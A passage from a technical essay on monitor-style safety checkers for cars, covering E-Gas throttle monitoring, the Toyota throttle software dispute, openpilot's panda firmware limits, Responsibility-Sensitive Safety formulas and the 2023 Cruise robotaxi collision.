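Suppose the driver lifts off the pedal at 2,500 revolutions per minute and the permissible torque falls to 30 newton-metres (Nm), including the margin. A fault in Level 1 holds the throttle open, and the engine keeps producing 150 Nm. Level 2 can detect the fault just by comparing the two torque figures, without identifying which of the many Level 1 functions failed.

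Level 2 can be much smaller than Level 1 because it calculates only an upper limit. Level 1 must find a good combination of air, fuel and spark for every condition, but a rough estimate is enough to show that the engine is producing five times the torque it should. The drawback is that the checker accepts small errors, such as an engine delivering 28 Nm when the driver wants none.

A checker that shares a processor with its doer can fail when the doer fails, so Level 3 tests the processor. A separate chip, the monitoring module, sends the processor a question at short intervals. To answer, the processor must run test data through a copy of the Level 2 calculations and confirm that the monitoring routines ran in the right order. If too many answers are wrong or arrive at the wrong time, the module cuts off the throttle motor without the processor. The processor also tests the module by deliberately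 sending it wrong answers and checking that it detects them.

The safe action is to cut the current to the throttle motor. A spring then returns the throttle to a nearly closed position, and the control unit can cut off fuel to limit engine speed. In the intended safe state, the engine produces too little torque to cause unintended acceleration, and the driver steers to the side of the road and brakes to a stop.

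The working group rated unintended acceleration ASIL B and allowed manufacturers to split the requirement, with Level 1 at QM(B) and Level 2 at B(B). E-Gas comes close to meeting the three conditions for a low-integrity doer, but only for this one hazard. Level 2 cannot detect that the driver is accelerating towards a wall.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

Toyota used its own design for electronic throttles, and a long dispute over it shows how hard it can be to establish a checker's integrity. After reports of its cars accelerating out of control, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles for floor mats that could trap the pedal and pedals that could stick. Many people also suspected the electronics. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA engineers to investigate, and the two agencies published their findings in February 2011.

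NASA's team examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested the hardware. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the high-speed incidents. They also found that two particular faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a valid pedal signal, and that the first might go unnoticed until the second occurred. They cautioned that not finding proof of an electronic cause did not rule one out.

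The software came under scrutiny again in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry failed to stop, injuring the driver and killing a passenger. Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer who had studied the source code for the plaintiffs, testified in October 2013 that the fail-safes depended too heavily on the software they were supposed to guard. A single task, called "Task X" in court, calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the fail-safes. Barr said one flipped bit in memory could stop this task while the rest of the software kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and the fail-safe code that should have responded would have stopped too.

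Barr described gaps in Toyota's other protections. A watchdog timer is meant to restart the processor if the software hangs, but a routine driven by a hardware timer kept resetting the watchdog and would continue to do so after Task X had stopped. Koopman and colleagues warn of the same weakness in heartbeat signals. A second chip could detect a disagreement between the brake pedal and the main processor, but according to Barr it did so only when the pedal position changed. A driver who was already braking when Task X stopped might have to take their foot off the brake before the chip would act. Barr also said that the 2005 Camry's main processor memory could not correct flipped bits, although Toyota had told NASA that it could.

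Philip Koopman, whose work on safety arguments the previous section described, also testified for the plaintiffs. He pointed out that the car had two pedal sensors but passed both signals through one converter, so a single fault in the converter could corrupt both readings.

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Nobody showed that a bit had flipped in that Camry that day, and a bit flip might leave no trace. Toyota maintained that its electronics were not to blame.

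The two investigations can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. NASA looked for a cause of reported incidents and did not find one in the electronics. Barr and Koopman argued that the design could not be relied on to contain a single fault, whether or not that fault had ever occurred on the road. For a doer rated QM, the question of fault containment matters more. Under E-Gas, if a Level 1 task stopped, Level 2 would keep running, and if Level 2 also stopped, the monitoring module would no longer receive correct answers.

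### A neural network behind a limiter

openpilot is comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. It runs on a $999 device that the owner fixes to the windscreen, with cameras and a computer inside. As 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains, it controls both steering and speed in some cars, while in others it only keeps the car in its lane and the manufacturer's cruise control handles the rest. The driver must supervise it throughout. The industry calls this Level 2 automation, which has nothing to do with Level 2 of E-Gas.

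Early versions of openpilot's doer relied partly on hand-written planning code. The current driving model learned to drive entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network, according to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026).

The model's commands pass through the panda, a small microcontroller that connects the windscreen device to the CAN bus, the network over which the car's control units exchange messages. Firmware on the panda checks each command and blocks any that break its rules. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else that runs on the windscreen device. The company invites users to experiment with the models and sensors as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

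comma.ai's current documentation, *Safety*, sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Both assume a driver who is paying attention, which comma.ai describes as necessary but not sufficient.

### The limits

The second requirement becomes a set of numbers for each make of car. An early set of openpilot safety notes gives them for Toyotas:

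- The steering command may not exceed 1,500 units in either direction, on Toyota's own torque scale.
- It must take at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to the maximum.
- It may not exceed the torque that the steering motor is actually producing by more than 350 units.
- When openpilot controls the speed, it may accelerate at no more than 0.15 g and brake at no more than 0.3 g (about 1.5 and 2.9 m/s²).

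Later Toyota code keeps the figures 1,500 and 350 but allows acceleration up to 2 m/s² and braking up to 3.5 m/s². In the Hondas described in the early notes, the brake message could command full braking, but the panda limited braking to a quarter of the maximum.

Some cars accept a steering angle instead of a torque. A fixed limit on the angle works badly because an angle suitable for turning in a car park would send the car off the road at motorway speed. In *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), comma.ai introduced a limit for Teslas that applies the same maximum sideways acceleration, and the same maximum rate of increase in it, at every speed. If the maximum acceleration were 3 m/s², the car could follow a curve with a radius of 33 metres at 10 m/s, but at 30 m/s the radius would have to be at least 300 metres.

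This rule depends on a correct speed reading. If the reading is too low, the checker allows too sharp a turn, so the firmware's tests for Fords include a maximum difference of 2 m/s between two speed signals. Even a checker this simple has sensors in its trusted base, though a speed reading is much easier to cross-check than a list of obstacles.

A false speed can make a car's steering unit allow too much torque, as an experiment by comma.ai showed. Many cars have a parking mode in which the steering motor may apply far more torque than usual, because turning the wheels of a nearly stationary car takes a lot of force. On a closed airstrip, the company's engineers made a Toyota Prius's steering unit act as if the car were parking while it was moving fast, and one of them thought the car was going to flip. openpilot's standard code never uses this mode. It sends only the messages that manufacturers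 provide for driver assistance, and the steering unit applies its own limits to those messages.

The car's own steering unit is a second checker behind the panda. According to the early notes, a Toyota's power steering would not respond to commands above 1,500 units even if the panda let them through. Electric power steering requires ASIL D because its motor is stronger than the driver. The panda is not an ASIL D device, as comma.ai acknowledges, so part of the safety case depends on the car manufacturer's development work.

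### What the driver can override

The panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". While it is false, the firmware blocks the steering and acceleration commands. It becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake pedal must always make it false immediately. The panda reads the pedals and buttons from the car's own messages, so a faulty neural network cannot stop it from detecting that the driver is braking.

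The firmware also guards against accidental engagement. *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, an older set of tests for Hyundais, checks that the firmware permits control only if cruise control has just switched on and the driver has recently pressed one of the accepted buttons. It also checks that pressing the cancel button withdraws permission.

The rule for the accelerator is less strict. At first, pressing it also cancelled openpilot, but many users disliked this and removed the code responsible. comma.ai later added an official option that keeps the steering active while the driver accelerates. The panda still blocks openpilot's speed commands while the driver's foot is on the pedal.

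The system can stay on when the driver turns the steering wheel, but the driver must be able to overpower it. In guidance for developers adding new cars, comma.ai set a 3 Nm limit on the extra effort a driver should need to correct the steering. It also wanted the driver to have at least a second before the car strayed significantly, whether from a completely wrong steering command or a sudden loss of steering torque in a bend.

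### Code size and testing

The safety firmware is part of opendbc, comma.ai's software for communicating with cars. It is written in C, which makes up about 12 per cent of the code in a July 2026 copy of the *opendbc* repository, compared with 77 per cent for Python. The C code covers every supported make, but any one car needs only the common rules and those for its own make.

When the panda starts, it sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode for the car. comma.ai automatically checks every firmware change, including for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules against error-prone constructions in C. The tests for each car variant must together execute every line of the safety code.

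A test can execute a line without detecting a mistake in it, so comma.ai also uses mutation testing. A program makes a small deliberate error in the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they are too weak. With version 0.11, comma.ai replaced its mutation testing tool, which took 45 minutes, with one that takes 30 seconds. It also cut the time for the safety tests by 31 per cent, reasoning that the safety checks are "threshold comparisons" and so need testing only around the boundaries. For example, a limit of 1,500 can be tested with values such as 1,500 and 1,501. A neural network allows no comparable shortcut because nobody can list its boundaries.

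These are good practices for code of this kind, but they do not amount to an ASIL. comma.ai says that it observes ISO 26262 guidelines and develops openpilot in good faith to meet US vehicle standards, but it offers no warranty that the system is fit for any purpose. Full line coverage also does not show that the limits are right. A test can confirm that the panda blocks a command of 1,501 units, but establishing whether 1,500 is safe requires experiments with cars and drivers.

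The code is also open, and modified versions, called forks, are common. comma.ai requires fork developers to keep the driver monitoring and the checks on excessive steering and braking. Any fork that changes the safety code must pass the full set of safety tests and may not use the openpilot name. comma.ai enforces these rules by banning offenders from its servers, but their software can still drive a car.

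### Why the checkers can stay small

E-Gas and openpilot both define unsafe behavior as torque that is too high. The checker can detect this using only data from the car and the driver, so it doesn't need to assess the road ahead.

In E-Gas, the pedal position directly measures how much acceleration the driver wants, and Level 2 compares the engine's behaviour with it. When cruise control is on, the permissible torque has to include whatever cruise control requests. Level 2 can then confirm that the engine is carrying out the request, but it no longer has independent evidence that the driver wants that acceleration.

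In openpilot, the driver's reaction time determines the limits. According to comma.ai, maximum steering within its sideways limits takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre off its path. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so it would reach the line in about 0.8 seconds. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, the car would already be 2.8 metres off course. The limit prevents a violent swerve, but it leaves very little time for anyone who is not already holding the wheel and watching the road.

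The safe action also depends on the driver. When the checker, the panda, blocks a steering command, it does nothing more, and the driver must steer. comma.ai writes that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option", which holds only while someone is ready to take over. On a bend with a 500-metre radius, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 1.25 m/s² to stay on course. If the steering suddenly straightened, the car would cross the 0.8 metres to the edge of its lane in just over a second.

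Regulators and standards bodies accept this division of labour for driver assistance. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), a lane-keeping standard that comma.ai uses for its limits, the driver always remains responsible for safe operation.

### What the limits leave unchecked

A neural network trained to cause a crash could do so without breaking any of openpilot's limits. A sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², less than a tenth of the 2.5 m/s² calculated above, moves a car 1.6 metres in four seconds, enough to put it partly into oncoming traffic. The panda would accept every command, because the same gentle steering is correct on a slight bend. Only the driver can tell the two cases apart. Under the malicious-doer test, the network would therefore be safety-relevant unless the driver counts as part of the checker.

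Limits on torque or acceleration cannot detect a dangerous failure to issue a command. For example, if the network misses a truck stopped in the lane, the car continues at its set speed. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that the steering may not avoid stopped or slow vehicles, pedestrians, barriers or other objects.

The limits can also prevent the car from braking hard enough when the network has detected a danger. At 20 m/s, a car braking at the limit of 3.5 m/s² needs 57 metres to stop, not counting any delay. If it starts braking 50 metres from a stationary truck, it hits the truck at about 25 km/h, whereas braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in 40 metres. At openpilot's highest set speed of 90 miles per hour, the stopping distance at the limit is about 230 metres. The limit protects against needless hard braking, but when harder braking is needed, it has to come from the driver or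 from the emergency braking system that many cars retain.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a federal investigation into openpilot crashes into slow or stopped vehicles, after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). The investigation covers about 30,000 devices. In one of the crashes, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an unoccupied police vehicle standing in a motorway lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died (快科技, *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查*, 2026). The RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot.

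The investigation is at a preliminary stage, and 汽车商业评论 cautions that a device may have been switched on without openpilot being in control. Some of the cars may also have been running forks that bypassed official safety limits. But even a checker that worked perfectly would not have prevented a crash of this type. In the harm-rate calculation, u (the share of unsafe outputs outside the definition) is close to 1 for stopped vehicles, so preventing a crash depends on the driver.

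The doer affects how dependable that driver is. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* recounts evidence dating back to about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to stay attentive during boring tasks. People who supervise reliable automation soon trust it too much and react more slowly when it fails. A neural network that makes fewer mistakes may therefore leave the driver less prepared for those that remain.

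comma.ai tries to counter this with a camera that watches the driver and an alert when attention lapses. However, a neural network interprets the camera images, and it runs on the windscreen device, outside the panda. This weakens the claim that functional safety does not depend on anything there. The panda's own rules would indeed survive a failure of the driver monitoring, but they were designed for a driver who is paying attention.

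### Without a driver

Without a driver, E-Gas can still detect that an engine is producing more torque than the control software requested. But it can no longer check whether the request was sensible, because there is no pedal input to compare it with. Its safe action, cutting the torque, is also no longer enough, because a car at motorway speed will roll for hundreds of metres and some other component has to steer and brake it.

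The change would be greater for openpilot. A gentle drift that an alert driver can easily correct might be rated C1 for controllability, which gives ASIL B if the possible injuries are fatal and the situation is common. With no driver, controllability becomes C3 and the same drift is an ASIL D hazard. The checker would need information about where the lane goes and what is in it to detect the drift.

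The existing limits would lose their justification as well, since comma.ai chose them to suit human reactions and human strength. A car accelerating sideways at 2.5 m/s² takes about 1.3 seconds to move two metres sideways, and at 20 m/s it travels 25 metres forward in that time. At 6 m/s² it would travel only 16 metres. A driver can make the sharper swerve by turning the wheel, but a driverless car could do so only if its checker allowed it. The checker would then have to distinguish a hard swerve that avoids a child from one that hits a cyclist, which a limit on steering torque cannot do.

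## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a definition of unsafe driving

A driverless car's checker has to judge each manoeuvre by its effect on the gaps between the car and other road users, so it needs a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can evaluate from positions and speeds. The best-known attempt at such a definition is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They pointed out that ISO 26262 deals with hardware faults and software bugs, but a car free of both can still crash by making bad decisions, and no standard defined a safe decision.

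RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It does not aim to prevent every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars around it close in, and it could avoid such positions only by staying off the road. RSS is modelled on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver who takes such care may still make reasonable assumptions about what other drivers will do.

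### Five rules and a response

RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

Under the right-of-way rule, for example, a car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction if it has room. For cutting in, RSS defines a safe sideways distance. This distance must leave a small margin between two cars side by side even if both accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which tested formal descriptions of dangerous situations on recordings from German motorways, used a response time of 0.6 seconds and 1.5 m/s² for both sideways acceleration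 and braking. With these values, two cars that start with no sideways speed need about 1.1 metres plus the margin. Cars 1.9 metres wide in the middle of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes are 1.6 metres apart, so they may drive alongside each other. A situation is dangerous only when the sideways distance and the distance along the road are both too short.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that each formal RSS rule pairs a condition with a "proper response". The condition uses only present quantities, such as the current gap, and while it holds, the car can avoid a collision by starting the response. RSS thus gives a checker both a definition of unsafe driving and a safe action. Eberhart and colleagues use the RSS distance as the safe following distance in their Simplex design.

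The car applies the rules to one other road user at a time. Each application limits how the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never contradict each other, which means the checker does not have to analyse all the vehicles in a scene together.

### The safe following distance

The example car's checker demands enough room to stop before a stationary obstacle. Behind a moving car this is more than necessary, because the car in front also covers some distance while it stops. RSS subtracts that distance:

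d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the shortest safe gap between the two cars.
- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, which the checker guards.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b is the deceleration that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards.
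- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The formula describes the worst case within these limits. The front car brakes at B while the rear car keeps accelerating at a until the response time ρ ends. By then the rear car has covered vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reached a speed of vᵣ + aρ. It then travels another (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) while braking to a stop at b. The front car stops within v_f²/(2B). If the initial gap exceeds the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, the rear car stops behind the front car.

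Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres during the response time, reaches 31 m/s and needs another 120 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56 metres. The required gap is therefore about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s. If the front car is stationary and a is zero, the formula reduces to the stopping distance that the example car uses.

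When the gap falls below d, the proper response is to brake at b or harder after the response time, until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and when the gap becomes too short, the definition of d guarantees enough room for the response, so the car either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short again.

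Strauss and Mitsch (2023) confirmed the result in *Slow Down, Move Over* using a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. They also proved that d is the shortest distance that works, because with any smaller gap, some permitted behaviour of the two cars ends in a collision. They left the sideways case to future research, partly because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first.

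The proof relies on b being smaller than B. In that case, once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is enough to compare where they start and where they stop. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined the case where the rear car has the better brakes. The rear car may then be able to stop short of the front car's final position and still hit it on the way. With b = 8 and B = 4 in the example, the formula gives a negative number, so a checker would let the cars drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car during the response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds are equal, so it needs a gap of at least 1.9 metres. Koopman and colleagues, whose study was funded by Mobileye's parent company Intel, extended the formula to cover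 such cases. A checker that adjusts B to the vehicle ahead, such as a heavily loaded lorry, would need the extended formula.

### What the checker must estimate

The car's sensors can measure the gap and the two speeds. The values of b and B are harder to obtain because they describe how the brakes would perform in an emergency. If a wet road reduces b from 4 to 3 m/s², the required gap in the example grows from 79 to 119 metres. A checker that still uses 4 m/s² will accept gaps up to 40 metres too short.

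The rain should also weaken the front car's braking. If B falls from 8 to 6 m/s², a gap of about 100 metres is enough. But the checker can use this shorter gap only if it can establish that both cars have equally poor grip. Koopman and colleagues point out that grip depends on the small patches of road under each tyre, not on the average for that stretch. In snow, a front car may brake hard on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

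A slope changes b as well, because gravity pulls the car downhill and the tyres press less firmly on the road. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² on a level road can brake at only about 3 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent. Bends leave less grip for braking because the tyres also have to turn the car. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 300 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total, at most 4 m/s² remains for braking.

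Braking ability also varies between vehicles and from one day to the next. Brakes lose force when they overheat or when a puddle splashes them, and cold or worn tyres grip less. The front car may also have better brakes or tyres than those the manufacturer fitted. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads.

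To apply the formula exactly, a checker would therefore have to estimate the friction under the tyres of both cars, the slope, banking and curvature of the road they will brake on, the condition of its own brakes and tyres, and the braking ability of the other car, which it has not encountered before. It would also have to anticipate changes during the stop, such as dry road giving way to ice. A weather service could help, but it would become safety-critical as soon as the checker relied on it.

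Designers could avoid the estimates by always assuming the worst, but a car that assumed ice on a warm summer day would keep a gap that other road users would hardly tolerate. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where the front car can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 g. A rear car that can brake at 0.6 to 1.0 g needs about 40 metres. On ice, where it may manage only 0.05 to 0.1 g, it needs 695 metres.

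Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small sets, which they call micro-operational design domains. Each has its own limits on braking, and the RSS proof applies within those limits. The checker switches sets as conditions change. After rain in freezing weather, for example, it would select a set that allows for patches of ice even if it had not detected any. Some sets may require the car to occasionally test its brakes.

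This lets the car keep shorter gaps in good conditions, but the proof helps only if the checker has selected the right set. The selector therefore becomes part of the trusted base, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal for several simple checkers. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the limits using a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. It calculates b from the road friction given in the model's output and adds extra distance when visibility is poor. The formula remains short, but the safety of the gap now depends on the output of a learned component.

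### IEEE 2846 and the choice of values

Even in fixed conditions, the formula can give very different distances depending on the values chosen for its parameters. One set of values that Hasuo cites, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, reduces the gap in the example to 70 metres. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses ρ = 0.6, a = 5, b = 6 and B = 8, which gives 53 metres. Its value of b was chosen to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. Hasuo defines b as the hardest comfortable braking, which leaves harder braking in reserve, while Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the car is capable of.

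B determines how cautious the car is about others. Raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap in the example from 79 to 90 metres. If B has no upper limit, the checker must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap becomes 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly keep well under 45 metres at this speed, so other cars would keep moving into even the 79-metre gap. They wanted regulators to set the values.

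IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses part of the problem. It covers the assumptions that an automated vehicle's safety model, whether RSS or another, makes about other road users. IEEE (2022) described its contents in slides shortly before publication. For each of several common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities that the model must limit. When the car follows another road user, the model must include a limit on how hard that road user may brake. When the car drives next to one, the list includes sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. Other scenarios cover junctions, oncoming traffic, people crossing the road and road users hidden from view.

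The standard expresses these limits as symbols and leaves the numbers to the designer. One manufacturer could choose 8 m/s² for B and require a gap of 79 metres, while another could choose 10 m/s² and require 90 metres. The standard also sets no pass mark for a scenario. Its scope excludes errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, as IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, states.

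At the time, regulators had provided only a few numbers. The slides mention a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². They also cite a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. One of IEEE's examples of using the standard is a doer/checker design, in which a monitor checks that the planner's path takes the assumptions into account.

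IEEE has since published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, with methods for choosing values, validating them and updating them as a scenario develops. In May 2026 it completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which covers more scenarios and road users, according to an IEEE status report (2026). The working group's eight voting members then included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

### What the proof is worth

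Supporters of RSS value it partly because it makes assumptions visible. In RSS, the assumed limit on the front car's braking is a number, B. Engineers can compare B with recordings of real braking, regulators can change it, and investigators can check after a crash whether the front car exceeded it. A learned planner may also rely on the car in front not braking too hard, but nobody can find that assumption among its weights. Hasuo adds that clear rules could help settle liability, because a manufacturer could show that its car had followed them.

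The proof also applies to any planner whose car carries out the proper response in time, so it remains valid after developers retrain the planner, unlike evidence from road testing. *Vision Zero* (2019), another paper on RSS, adds that if everyone followed the rules, accidents caused by driving decisions would become rare.

Defenders accept that RSS excludes some possible events, and argue that any usable definition must do so. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car required never to hit the vehicle in front would have to allow for the strongest brakes on any vehicle in the world. Human drivers routinely make less extreme assumptions. Hasuo compares the excluded events to a comet striking the front car and stopping it suddenly.

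Critics reply that some of the events RSS excludes are realistic. Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the front car faster than its brakes could, a slippery load spilled across the road, and brakes that fail during an emergency stop. If front cars brake harder than the assumed maximum, B, in one emergency stop in a thousand, the proof covers only the other 999. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their model of the cars' motion because it would have made the equations much harder to solve. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS also cannot ensure a safe distance from a car that perception has missed.

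Software can detect some departures from the model while the car drives. Strauss and Mitsch generated a monitor automatically from their formal model. It checks whether the rear car is following the rules and the front car is staying within its assumed limits. The monitor consists of simple arithmetic comparisons, so it would suit a small checker. But by the time it detects that the front car is braking harder than B, the gap may already be too short.

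RSS can also be too strict. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test scenarios for automated vehicles, notes that the formula can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision, because it assumes the car may accelerate during the response time and then brake cautiously. A gap shorter than d does not mean a crash is imminent. A checker that brakes whenever the gap falls below d will therefore make many false interventions in dense traffic, unless the planner keeps a larger gap.

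### How much of unsafe driving RSS covers

RSS comes closest to a complete definition of "unsafe" for collisions between road users who can see each other. It covers following another vehicle, oncoming traffic, lane changes and junctions, and includes a proof that no collision can occur in these situations if everyone complies. But Eberhart and colleagues note that engineers have to derive a separate rule for each driving scenario, so RSS covers only scenarios that somebody has thought of.

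The formulas concern distances to other road users and do not limit how fast a car may take an empty bend. The planner that approaches a 40-metre bend at 20 m/s would pass an RSS check and leave the road. Of Stahl and colleagues' six criteria for a safe path, RSS mainly addresses contact with other road users and some of the traffic rules. It does not check whether the tyres have enough grip for the path or whether the car can physically follow it. RSS would also let a malicious planner brake at up to B for no reason on a crowded motorway, because the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance.

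Some omissions are deliberate, because RSS defines when a car is to blame, and people can be killed in crashes that are not the car's fault. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car drive at normal speed, assuming the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. The assumption is reasonable because a stricter checker would force cars to crawl past every crossing. However, the severity rating in ISO 26262 depends on the injuries, which are the same whoever is at fault.

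A similar problem arises when the car in front hides a stationary vehicle. RSS lets the rear car assume that the front car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. In the wet-road example, the rear car follows 119 metres behind at 30 m/s. If the front car swerves around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment, the rear car travels 15 metres before it starts to brake. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² and has no room to swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 60 km/h, even though it has complied with RSS throughout.

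For pedestrians in the road, the result depends heavily on how they are assumed to move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a residential street who might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. That person moves 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. A child who accelerates for a full second before slowing down moves two metres. The proof holds for both values, but a checker that assumes half a second will accept paths that hit the child.

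RSS therefore meets the completeness condition only for a narrower safety goal than avoiding serious harm. Under this goal, the car must not cause a collision with a road user it has correctly detected, as long as that road user and the road surface stay within the chosen limits. To justify a QM planner for the wider goal, designers would have to add checks on grip, road edges and the car's own capabilities. They would also have to decide which collisions the car must try to prevent even when it would not be to blame for them, and accept the larger gaps and lower speeds this requires.

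## The Cruise collision of October 2023 and the choice of a safe action

RSS, like the example car's checker, responds to danger by braking, to a standstill if necessary. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what is around or under it. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

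Cruise (2024) published two investigations together, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes. The accident is relevant here because Cruise's software had to choose a way of stopping that was safe in the car's present state, as a checker must after rejecting a plan. The public record does not present the software as a doer/checker pair, and it may not have been one. Cruise also blacked out long passages about the design. The accident is therefore not evidence of how well checkers detect unsafe plans.

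### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, which the pedestrian had entered against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data:

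| Seconds from the robotaxi's contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h; the robotaxi is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres short of the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 31 km/h, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
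| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath, and reaches 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | It detects a fault in its own motion and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely only if it had requested braking by the time she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car had earlier warnings. Nearly five seconds before contact, its software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the car's way. The car had also accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time.

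That disagreement does not extend to the second movement. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car pulled over

One part of Cruise's software detected collisions and chose the response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car was hit, and how severe the collision seemed. After the most serious collisions, the car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After less serious ones, it could make an "outermost lane stop" to get clear of moving traffic. The industry calls the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term only means a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

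The software had trouble recognising the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and by the time the Cruise car hit her it detected only an unknown object. According to Exponent, this did not affect the response, because the collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian.

To work out which side of the car had taken the impact, the software used the position where it had tracked the pedestrian just beforehand. She was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose the outermost lane stop.

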